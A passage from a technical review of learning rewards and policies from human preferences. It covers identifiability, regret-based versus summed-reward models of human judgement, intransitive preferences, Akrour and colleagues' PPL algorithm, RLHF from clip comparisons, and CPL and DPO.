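In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions a learner still could not tell apart after infinitely many answers. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero wherever a run ends. The additions cancel along a trajectory except for a term that depends on where it starts, so the best policy stays the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also harmless.

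| Unlimited answers of this kind | What they leave open | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards for steps that cannot happen | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | At least the scale; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero in place | Not always, if chance plays a part |
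| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the scale, shaping and unreachable steps | Not always, if chance plays a part |
| Error-free choices between gambles over trajectories | The scale, shaping and unreachable steps | Yes |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an expert who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't, because how often the expert errs indicates how strong the preference is. Skalse and colleagues stress that the results rely heavily on the precise form of the errors and on having infinite data. A real dataset can be far from meeting these conditions, as with the thousand error-free answers about crashes.

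The first row also assumes that the expert can compare segments of different lengths, even a single step with an empty trajectory. Researchers often show segments of equal length, and in that case adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward leaves the preferences between equal-length segments the same, but the agent now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Subtracting a large enough constant is more dangerous, because the agent then loses so much at each step that it does best by ending the run as soon as possible, which may mean crashing if a collision ends the run.

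Rewards for steps that are impossible in the environment where the agent learns can matter if it then works in a different one. For example, if simulated pedestrians never stumble, comparing simulated runs cannot determine the reward for what the robot does when a real pedestrian stumbles.

### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

All this assumes that people compare segments by the rewards they contain, which Knox and colleagues doubt. They describe two short recordings of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the recording ends before it hits. In the other, the car avoids an imminent crash but gets scraped. The first contains no penalty and the second a small one, so a learner that adds up rewards would predict that people prefer the first, but most people would presumably choose the second.

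Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the agent's actions fall short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\bigr]$$

Here $\sigma$ is a segment, $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected return from state $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the highest expected return after taking action $a_t$ there. A segment in which every action is optimal has zero regret, even if bad luck leads to a poor outcome. The probability of preferring a segment follows the same logistic curve as before, but with differences in regret instead of reward.

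To compare the two accounts, the researchers taught people recruited online the rules of a delivery game, in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After filtering, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing scores 0.69. Neither predicted individual answers well. The typical probability given to a person's actual answer was about 0.57 with regret and 0.54 with summed reward, compared with 0.50 for guessing. When data were scarce, the rewards learned with regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with summed reward. With plenty of data, both approaches led to near-optimal driving.

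When filtering their data, Knox and colleagues removed anyone who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which they took as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. This is sensible quality control, but it also removes the mistakes that a Bradley-Terry learner would use to infer how bad a collision is.

An expert who judges by regret could in theory resolve the choice between A and B. If the gamble is between winning 9 and losing 10, she ranks the safe action above both results, because gambling was a mistake even when it paid off. If the prize is 11, she ranks both results above the safe action. Knox and colleagues prove that preferences of this kind identify the best policies even when the expert never errs. But she can give such answers only if she already knows how likely B is to crash and how much risk is acceptable. A recording of a fast, successful run shows neither, so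 if she judges only what she sees, her answers leave out the risk. This undermines the argument that comparisons are easy because the expert only has to recognise the better run.

Later studies mostly agree that summed reward poorly describes how people judge segments. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each segment's return, and in some comparisons most still preferred the segment with the lower return, because a high-scoring segment can look clumsy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has its simulated expert compare whole trajectories for this reason. *SP3O* (2026) keeps the summed reward but adds the value of the segment's last state and action. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people who judge part of a language model's reasoning also consider where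 it is likely to lead. The choice between the two accounts matters less for whole runs. They predict the same preference if both runs start in the same state, both reach an end and chance plays no part.

Treating people's judgements about regret as judgements about reward isn't always harmful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. The learner ends up with something close to negative regret, which is zero for the best actions and below zero for all others. Maximising the sum of these values still selects the best actions, unless the learner has added a constant to each value, which comparisons of equal-length segments can't rule out.

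People's answers also depend on what researchers teach and ask them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues randomly assigned people to different instructions in the delivery game. Teaching people to calculate either summed reward or regret moved their answers towards the one they were taught. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret.

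They also tried a version with tunnels that send the van to random places. In that version, one question was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, but it shifted them towards judging decisions instead. These experiments had nine or ten people per group, so the details are uncertain. Still, a designer who wants to learn about risk can't assume that people will consider it when asked "Which do you prefer?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking people to judge both outcomes and decisions, so that a system can learn from the first that winning a lottery is better than losing and from the second that buying the ticket was a mistake.

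### When preferences go round in a circle

Preferences must also be transitive for a reward function to represent them, so someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. No scores can represent a cycle, because X would need a higher score than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. Swamy and colleagues point out that cycles arise easily when a learner pools answers from several people. If three people rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

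Whether individuals have circular preferences is harder to establish. Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people's choices between gambles went in circles. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reanalysed his data along with those from more than 20 other studies and found that most were consistent with transitive preferences that vary over time. It gives the example of a professor who always meets a student at the place nearest to where she is teaching. Because she teaches in three different buildings, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her preferences on any given day are transitive. A Bradley-Terry learner that pooled all her choices would give the three places equal scores and miss the pattern.

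Other researchers think some circles are real. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people predictably violated a weaker, statistical form of transitivity, although the professor's choices violate it too. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed gambles to provoke circles and concluded that the circles they found were more than noise. This evidence doesn't suggest that a careful expert will often go in circles when she compares recordings of a robot. It is more worrying for gambles, because questions about risk would have to use them.

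The gambles came from the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, which can also affect a learner whose expert is consistent. Suppose three policies each produce runs with three equally likely quality scores: 2, 4 or 9 for the first policy, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. All three average 5. When runs are paired at random, the first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A learner that ranks policies by counting wins would find a cycle even though the expert's preferences contain none.

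The Bradley-Terry model requires more than transitive choices. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), it fits exactly only if the log-odds of the choices add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If an expert picks X over Y 73% of the time and Y over Z 73% of the time, an exact fit requires her to pick X over Z 88% of the time. If she picks X over Z 99% of the time, perhaps because only that comparison makes a collision obvious, her choices are still transitive, but no reward fits them exactly. The closest fit can reverse the ranking she would give after careful thought.

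### Asking about gambles instead

An expert could compare policies or gambles instead of single runs. A program could ask whether she prefers a robot that is always slow or one that is fast 99% of the time and crashes 1% of the time, then change the percentages and ask again. Ten questions, each halving the remaining range, would find her tipping point to within about 0.1 percentage points. If she accepts a crash rate of at most 0.5%, then the drop in value from slow to crashing is 199 times the gap between fast and slow. The result in the last row of the table guarantees that such answers are enough if the expert's choices are consistent.

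This answers the objection about information, but it loses much of what made comparisons attractive. The expert again has to decide how much crash risk to accept for more speed, though in a form that is easier to think about than a penalty. She can't rely on watching the robot, because ten recorded runs of B have a 90% chance of containing no crash, so she has to reason about a small probability that someone else has estimated.

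The expert may find the same choice easier if it is described as a record of many trips. She could compare 100 slow deliveries with 99 fast ones and one crash, which lets her picture the probability. But a learner can use her answer only if rewards add up across trips, so that a second crash is exactly as bad as the first.

Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference directly by asking five people, in more than 25,000 cases, how much they would pay to replace one language model response with a better one. The five reported that this took only about 6–10% longer per case than choosing between the responses. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The test favoured the first model because it had been trained on the quantity it was predicting, and nobody actually paid the amounts they stated. It is also much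 easier to put a price on a better answer about data structures than on an injury, and the designers of the −60 reward failed at a task close to pricing an injury.

Questions about gambles also require someone to know the odds. To be 95% confident that a policy crashes on fewer than 1% of runs, a designer needs about 300 runs without a crash, around real people or in a simulator that reproduces how they behave.

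## Scoring whole policies from an expert's rankings

Akrour and colleagues designed their 2011 algorithm, Preference-based Policy Learning (PPL), for an expert who has time to judge anywhere from a few dozen to a couple of hundred runs. She watches a robot try one policy after another and ranks the runs. From her ranking, the program learns a return estimate, which scores whole policies, and the robot uses it to evaluate further policies without her. The ranking gives only an order, so the program has to choose how far apart the scores are, and that choice matters for safety.

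### Robots without a simulator, a reward or a teacher

Akrour and colleagues had in mind swarms of many small, possibly unreliable robots that work together. Simulating a swarm takes a lot of computation, because the amount needed grows faster than the number of robots. The simulations are also inaccurate. Manufacturing leaves small differences between the robots, so even physical experiments give widely varying results, and no single simulation can match them closely.

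Writing a reward is hard because the target behaviour describes the whole swarm, so nobody knows what reward an individual robot should get, as Akrour and colleagues explain in *APRIL*. Demonstrating the behaviour is no easier, because the expert can hardly take the place of one small robot among many and usually doesn't know what it should do. The 2011 article compares this to working out how an ant should behave so that its colony achieves a given task.

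Without a simulator, PPL also has to work from whatever the robot itself records. A simulator could provide each robot's distance from its target or from the other robots, but a real robot with simple sensors can't measure these distances.

### Demonstrate, rank, learn, generate

The program starts with two policies, which the expert puts in order. It then repeats four steps:

1. Demonstrate: the robot runs a new policy for a fixed number of time steps while the expert watches.
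2. Rank: the expert places this policy in her ranking of the earlier ones.
3. Learn: the program fits the return estimate to the whole ranking.
4. Generate: the robot makes random changes to the best policy so far, tries out the results, and picks the most promising one to demonstrate next.

Random starting policies are usually too uninteresting to rank. The program therefore picks a first policy that spreads its time over as many different situations as possible, and a second that is as different as possible from the first. In the experiments, this choice of starting policies made little difference after the first few rounds.

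### Describing what the robot did

To score a policy, the program needs a description of it. In the experiments, each policy was a small neural network with 121 weights, so one option was to use those weights as the description. But the expert judges only behaviour, and two policies with almost the same weights can behave very differently. A tiny change can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else.

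Akrour and colleagues instead use a behavioural representation, which the program builds from the robot's log. At each time step the robot records its sensor readings and motor commands. If this record differs from the centre of every existing cluster by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$ in at least one reading, it becomes the centre of a new cluster. The description of a policy $\pi$ is then a list of the shares of time it spends in each cluster:

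$$\mu_\pi[i] = \frac{\text{number of time steps within } \varepsilon \text{ of centre } i}{H}$$

where $H$ is the length of the run. For example, a robot might spend 70% of its time driving straight with nothing nearby, 20% driving along a wall and 10% turning on the spot, which gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If a later policy discovers a fourth kind of situation, the old description becomes (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and remains valid.

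The designer only has to choose how finely to separate situations, without saying in advance which ones matter. With a threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.45$, the experiments produced fewer than 1,000 clusters. A smaller threshold would allow finer distinctions, but the number of clusters grows exponentially as the threshold shrinks, which Akrour and colleagues call the main limitation of their approach.

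The description also omits whatever the sensors miss. A robot with only distance sensors may record the same readings when it bumps into a person as when it bumps into a cupboard. A score based on those readings could not then penalise one collision more than the other, however clearly the expert ranked them.

### From a ranking to a score

The return estimate is a weighted sum, $J(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_\pi[i]$, with one weight for each cluster. Because the $\mu_\pi[i]$ are shares of time, the score is roughly the average weight of the situations the robot was in, and the order of events makes no difference. The program finds the weights by solving

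$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i,j}\xi_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_i) - J(\pi_j) \ge 1 - \xi_{ij},\quad \xi_{ij} \ge 0$$

for every pair in which the expert ranks $\pi_i$ above $\pi_j$. The better policy should score at least 1 point more, and this required lead is the margin. The slack $\xi_{ij}$ is the amount by which the lead falls short. It allows the program to satisfy a preference only partly, or to go against it, at a price of $C$ per point. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ keeps the weights small, so among all the weights that fit the ranking equally well, the program picks the smallest.

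Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this method doesn't infer how strong a preference is. It requires the same margin whether the expert slightly prefers a smoother run or strongly prefers a run that avoids a crash. Wirth and colleagues noted in 2017 that all existing methods weighted preferences equally, although preferences about high-risk trajectories might matter more when the aim is to prevent major accidents.

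Describing behaviour by shares of time makes this worse, because serious harm can be brief. Suppose two runs of 2,000 steps are identical except for ten steps, during which one robot pushes against a person while the other drives freely. Their descriptions differ by 0.005 in each of two clusters. With a single preference, the gap between the scores is $C$ times the sum of the squared differences, up to a maximum of 1. If $C$ is 1, as in the experiments, the harmless run is ahead by 0.00005. If the runs had differed for half of the time instead, the gap would be 0.5, which is 10,000 times as large, even though the expert may care much less about that difference than about the ten steps of pushing. The gap for those ten steps would reach the maximum only if $C$ were at least 20,000.

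### A river with six states

Akrour and colleagues analyse their algorithm on an artificial river. A swimmer starts at the left end of a row of states and has to reach the right end. The policy gives a direction for each state, so the swimmer gets as far as the first state where the policy's direction is left. For this problem they simplify the description to a 1 for each state the swimmer visits and a 0 for each other state. The expert always prefers the policy that takes the swimmer further.

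Take a river with six states, and suppose the expert has seen policies that reach states 2, 4 and 5. Their descriptions are (1,1,0,0,0,0), (1,1,1,1,0,0) and (1,1,1,1,1,0). Ranking state 4 above state 2 by a margin of 1 requires $w_3 + w_4 \ge 1$, and ranking state 5 above state 4 requires $w_5 \ge 1$. These two conditions also put state 5 far enough above state 2. The smallest weights that meet them are

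$$w = (0,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 0)$$

The program splits the 1 equally between states 3 and 4 because $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$ is less than $1^2 + 0^2$. The three policies then score 0, 1 and 2.

An untried policy that reaches state 6 scores 2, the same as the policy that stops at state 5. The expert would prefer the untried policy, but state 6 has zero weight because no run in her ranking has visited it. A robot that maximised only the score would have no reason to visit state 6.

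For this reason, the program adds a bonus for diversity when it chooses the next policy to demonstrate. To compare two policies, it counts the clusters that only the first visits ($a$), those that only the second visits ($b$) and those that both visit ($m$):

$$\Delta = \frac{a + b - m}{\sqrt{(a+m)(b+m)}}$$

This is −1 if both policies visit exactly the same clusters, and it rises as they overlap less. The diversity term $E(\pi)$ is the value of $\Delta$ for the most similar policy the expert has already seen. The robot then demonstrates the candidate with the highest value of

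$$F(\pi) = J(\pi) + \alpha\,E(\pi)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much diversity counts. The program raises $\alpha$ after a demonstration that beats all the earlier ones and lowers it a little after one that doesn't. In the river, the numbers are:

| Furthest state reached | Has the expert seen it? | Score $J$ | Diversity $E$ | $F$ with $\alpha = 1$ | $F$ with $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
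| 1 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | No | 0.5 | −0.58 | −0.08 | −1.23 |
| 4 | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | Yes | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | No | 2 | −0.73 | 1.27 | −0.19 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the program chooses the policy that reaches state 6. With $\alpha = 3$, it chooses a policy that never leaves the start, only because no demonstrated policy covers so little of the river. The choice changes at about $\alpha = 2.7$.

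Akrour and colleagues prove that the algorithm makes progress in a river of any length $N$. At each step, the chance of generating a policy that gets exactly one state further than the best so far is at least $1/(eN)$, or about 6% with six states. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the program will choose this new policy over policies that get less far. Repeated failures lower $\alpha$, but the proof doesn't establish how long this takes.

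The river is also an unusually easy problem. Every move succeeds, the expert never errs, and the description shows exactly how far the swimmer got. A small change can always improve the policy. A robot in a maze, however, may have to drive away from its goal before reaching it. The proof doesn't cover such cases, so evidence that PPL works on robots has to come from experiments.

### Three tests in simulation

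Akrour and colleagues designed PPL for robots without a simulator, but they tested it in a simulator called Roborobo so that others could reproduce the results. Simulated experts supplied the rankings. All results are averages over 41 runs.

They compared PPL with two simpler methods. Novelty search always demonstrates the policy that differs most from earlier ones and learns nothing from the expert's judgements. The expert-only method generates new policies in the same way as PPL but consults the expert directly instead of using a learned score.

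In the first task, a robot on a four-by-four grid had to reach the opposite corner within 16 moves and stay there. Novelty search found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, while PPL needed about 30. On such a small problem, trying something different each time is enough to find a solution. But novelty search doesn't build on its successes, so it produced an average of two optimal policies in the first 100 demonstrations, compared with about 25 for PPL.

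In the second task, the robot had 2,000 time steps to reach the far end of a maze. An ideal robot would have needed about 1,000. Its eight infrared sensors had a range of only six centimetres, so it could not tell apart places away from the walls. PPL first reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for the expert-only method. Akrour and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned score, which filters out unpromising policies before the expert sees them. Novelty search did worse than both, probably because there are far more ways to behave differently in a maze than on a small grid.

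The number of comparisons the expert must make to rank 39 demonstrations depends on her method. If she compares each new demonstration only with the best so far, as Akrour and colleagues describe in *APRIL*, she makes 38 comparisons. If she inserts each one into a complete ranking, she may need up to 171, even with binary search.

In the third task, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena while staying close together. They started in random places, and their sensors could hardly distinguish the other robot from an obstacle. The simulated expert counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while the two were near each other. Most policies let the robots wander apart, so good behaviour was rare. PPL needed about a tenth as many demonstrations as the expert-only method, and novelty search was slightly worse than the expert-only method.

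The learned score thus saved the expert more time on the two harder tasks, where chance alone seldom produces a good policy. The saving depended on how the program described behaviour. In the maze, Akrour and colleagues also tried learning a score directly from the 121 network weights, but this version learned very little and was no faster than the expert-only method. Both versions used the same learning algorithm, so the failure supports the researchers' view that preferences about behaviour are hard to learn from a policy's parameters.

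### Runs the expert never sees

The comparison of 39 with 140 counts only the runs the expert has to judge. The robot also has to run every candidate policy, because without a simulator this is the only way to find out which situations the policy leads to. In the maze, the program generated seven variations ten times between demonstrations, so the robot did 70 runs for each one the expert saw. By PPL's 39th demonstration, the robot had completed about 2,600 runs on its own, not counting those for the starting policies. The expert-only method needed only 140 runs in all if it showed the expert every policy it tried, as its description suggests.

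This trade-off is reasonable for a few small robots in an empty arena, but a wheeled robot among people would have to make thousands of runs with untested policies that nobody had approved beforehand. The demonstrations are no safer, because the expert judges the robot's behavior only after it has happened.

The diversity bonus adds to the danger, because it favours unfamiliar behaviour of any kind. Suppose state 6 of the river is a waterfall. The numbers in the table stay the same, so with $\alpha = 1$ the program still picks the policy that goes there. The expert would then rank this policy last, and state 6 would get a negative weight, but only after the swimmer had gone over the waterfall. Removing the bonus only partly helps, because an unfamiliar situation has a weight of zero, which is still higher than the weight of any situation the robot has learned to avoid.

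A designer could give unfamiliar situations a negative weight instead. That would keep the swimmer away from the waterfall, but also from state 6 when it is the goal, because nothing in the robot's records distinguishes the two cases. To tell them apart, the program would need some prior knowledge of what is dangerous, which PPL deliberately avoids using. *APRIL* replaces the diversity bonus with a better way of choosing what to show the expert, but the robot still has to run the candidate policies.

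### Ranking actions instead of policies

Preference-based policy iteration, the method of Cheng and colleagues behind the chemotherapy experiment, ranks the actions available in each state. In state $s$, action $a$ is better than action $a'$ under the current policy $\pi$ if

$$P\bigl(\tau(a) \succ \tau(a')\bigr) > P\bigl(\tau(a') \succ \tau(a)\bigr)$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the trajectory that results from taking $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. As with the chemotherapy doses, the program compares simulated runs and trains a separate classifier for each pair of actions. To choose an action, every classifier votes, and the action with the most votes wins.

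Cheng and colleagues developed their method from an older one that learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. Such a clear winner becomes less likely as the number of actions grows, and they tested up to 17 different forces for balancing a pole on a cart. By comparing pairs, their method can also learn from a clear preference between two mediocre actions. With more actions to choose from, it learned a successful policy more often than the older method.

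Ranking actions also shows the learner where a run went wrong. In PPL, the expert may rank a run low because of one bad turn, but the program has to attribute the low ranking to every situation in which that run spent more time than the better ones. Akrour and colleagues recognised this and suggested, as future work, learning from fragments of a run.

However, to compare two actions in a state, the program must return to that state and try each of them. Preference-based policy iteration therefore needs a simulator, which robot swarms lacked. It also needs many comparisons. The chemotherapy program chose among four doses, which make six pairs, and it compared each pair ten times, for a total of 60 comparisons in every state it examined. A program can apply a written rule that many times, but a doctor would run out of time after a few states.

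## Learning a reward for each step, or a policy directly

Comparing short segments of runs narrows down where the agent went wrong, and the agent doesn't have to return to a particular state to produce them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips. They trained a neural network to assign each step a reward that explained people's preferences, then used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise that reward. Later researchers dropped the reward model and fitted the policy directly to the preferences. This is simpler, but without a reward model, a designer has less to inspect before a robot goes near people.

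### Fitting a reward to short clips

The agent keeps learning from the current reward model $\hat r$ while a person compares segments from its runs and the reward model trains on her answers. She can also call a tie or say that she can't compare two segments. The program leaves out the pairs she can't compare.

The reward model predicts each answer with the Bradley-Terry formula, adding up its rewards over each segment. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

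$$L(\hat r) = -\sum \Bigl[\mu_1 \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Bigr]$$

where the sum runs over all the pairs. If the person picks the first segment, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0, and if she calls a tie, both are 0.5. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the answers she actually gave.

For example, suppose the reward model is a table that gives 0 for waiting, 0.2 for driving freely and 0.6 for squeezing past someone. In one segment the robot waits and then drives, for a total of 0.2. In the other it drives and then squeezes past, for a total of 0.8. The model gives the first segment a 35% chance of being preferred, but the expert picks it, so the loss is 1.04. The update raises the reward of each step in the preferred segment by the learning rate times the model's error, $1 - 0.35$, and lowers the reward of each step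 in the other segment by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.5, waiting rises to 0.32 and squeezing past falls to 0.28. Driving stays at 0.2 because it appears in both segments. The model now gives the preferred segment a 51% chance, and the loss is 0.67. With a neural network instead of a table, the update would also change the rewards of similar situations.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the difference, so the model never predicts an answer with more than 95% confidence. This stops a careless click from making a crash look nearly harmless. But it makes it harder to tell a bad outcome from a terrible one, because the model predicts that the person picks the better clip 94% of the time when the reward gap is 4.6 and 95% of the time when it is 100.

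### Simulated robots and Atari games

The researchers tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks, comparing it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 700 comparisons from a simulated expert, the agent did nearly as well as with the true reward, and with 1,400 it did slightly better. People's comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot, which learned more from people because the researchers had told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

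Seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated answers, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but it never caught up on Breakout and Space Invaders. Training with 5,500 human answers per game often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer simulated ones. The agent trained by people never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The human-trained agent beat one trained on the true reward in the racing game Enduro, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing other cars. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences are unreliable.

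Christiano and colleagues also tried the method on tasks that have no reward function, which are the tasks it is meant for. They taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons and a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg with 800. They made the comparisons themselves, in under an hour for each task.

In the benchmark tasks, the raters' instructions contained much of the specification. For the one-legged robot, raters had to put movement to the right first and use height to break ties, a ranking rule like the one for the crowd-crossing robot. They were also told to judge only what they saw in the clip. Since instructions can push people towards summed reward, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later showed, we can't tell from these results how well the method would work with people who judge in their own way. The original benchmark penalised large motor forces,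 but the researchers removed this penalty because people can't see forces in a video. A real robot trained on such clips would not learn to limit its motor forces.

The method also needs answers throughout training. When the researchers collected all the answers at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a successor that reuses the agent's old experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes. In a benchmark with a simulated expert, both methods did well only when the expert made no errors.

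### Which step deserves the credit?

A judgement on a segment doesn't show which of its steps earned it. Suppose the expert prefers a segment in which the robot slows down and passes behind a pedestrian to one in which it speeds up and cuts in front, and that the difference in return is 2. All of these rewards fit:

| | Slow down | Pass behind | Speed up | Cut in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
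| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| D | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The predicted probability that the expert will choose the first segment is 88% in every row, so the loss is the same. But the resulting policies can be very different. Under B and C, speeding up is as good as slowing down. Under D, the robot has a reason to slow down repeatedly and never pass anyone.

Comparisons that combine the steps differently would narrow the choice. If the expert also prefers slowing down before cutting in front over speeding up before cutting in front, B and C no longer fit well. But a real robot seldom repeats a step exactly, and it passes through far more situations than anyone can compare. The neural network handles the rest by treating similar situations alike, but the similarities it uses may not match what the expert cares about.

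Asking about single steps would remove the ambiguity, but people find them hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead weights each step of a segment by its similarity to steps in an expert's demonstrations. That may work well, but it requires someone who can perform the task, a requirement that comparisons were supposed to remove.

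### Policies without a reward model

A policy already assigns a number to each action, namely the probability of choosing it. In contrastive preference learning (CPL), these probabilities take the place of a reward model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume that the expert judges by regret. The regret of an action with its sign reversed is called the advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. They also assume that the best policy gets a small bonus for acting randomly, of a size set by $\alpha$. The advantage of every action then follows from how often the best policy chooses it:

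$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Substituting this into the formula for the expert's answers gives

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\Bigl(-\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \bigl[\log \pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \log \pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\bigr]\Bigr)}$$

where $\sigma^+$ is the segment the expert prefers. The only unknown is now the policy, so the program looks for the policy that makes her answers most probable. Take two segments of two steps each, with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both 1. If the policy gives the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.2. If it gives the other segment's actions 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.4. The predicted chance of the expert's answer is 0.2 divided by 0.6, or one third. Training raises it by making the actions in the preferred segment more probable relative to the others.

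This also removes the problem of the unknown constant, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. However, many policies can still fit the same answers. Suppose the expert compares two single actions in the same state. One policy chooses the better action 50% of the time, the worse one 25% and something else 25%. Another chooses them 2% and 1% of the time and does something nobody has ever tried the other 97%. Both policies fit her answer equally well. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected segment less weight in the loss, which favours policies that stick to actions in the recordings.

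In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) make a similar substitution for language models. They want responses that earn a high reward $r$ without moving too far from an existing model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $\beta$ setting the penalty for moving away. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ can then be written in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

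$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Two robot segments usually start in different states, so the corresponding terms don't cancel. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which each segment is a single step and both start in the same state.

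Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks for a simulated robot arm against P-IQL, which first learns a score for each step and then uses the scores to train a policy from recordings. The simulated expert judged by regret, as CPL assumes. When the policy could read the positions of objects directly and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images and equally sparse comparisons, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks. CPL trained 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter as many parameters. Results were mixed on four walking and hopping datasets with 100 or 500 human preferences each. CPL scored 109 against 89 for P-IQL on one hopping dataset, but only 48 against 72 on one walking dataset. They suggest that the person who labelled the walking data followed fixed rules that had little to do with regret.

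*SP3O* also does without a reward model. Several people answer the same query, and the program applies the logistic formula in reverse to turn the share who prefer one segment into a difference in return between the two. The larger the difference, the more it raises the probability of the actions in the better segment. This works for segments that start in different states, even when chance affects what happens next. But if everyone agrees, the formula gives an infinite difference, so a designer has to cap it. Since people are likely to agree about crashes, the cap would often determine how heavily a crash counts against a segment.

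Language model developers use both routes. Rafailov and colleagues reported that, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning with a reward model. Later comparisons favour DPO less clearly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case with a sparse true reward in which a separate reward model needs far fewer comparisons than DPO does. A model trained with DPO can also score responses, using the logarithm in the formula above. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports that these scores generalise less well to unfamiliar data than those of a separate reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a reliance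 on surface wording. The scores generalised worse to paraphrases and translations, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which route is better depends on the models, the amount of data and how accurate the assumptions are.

### Updating on whole segments

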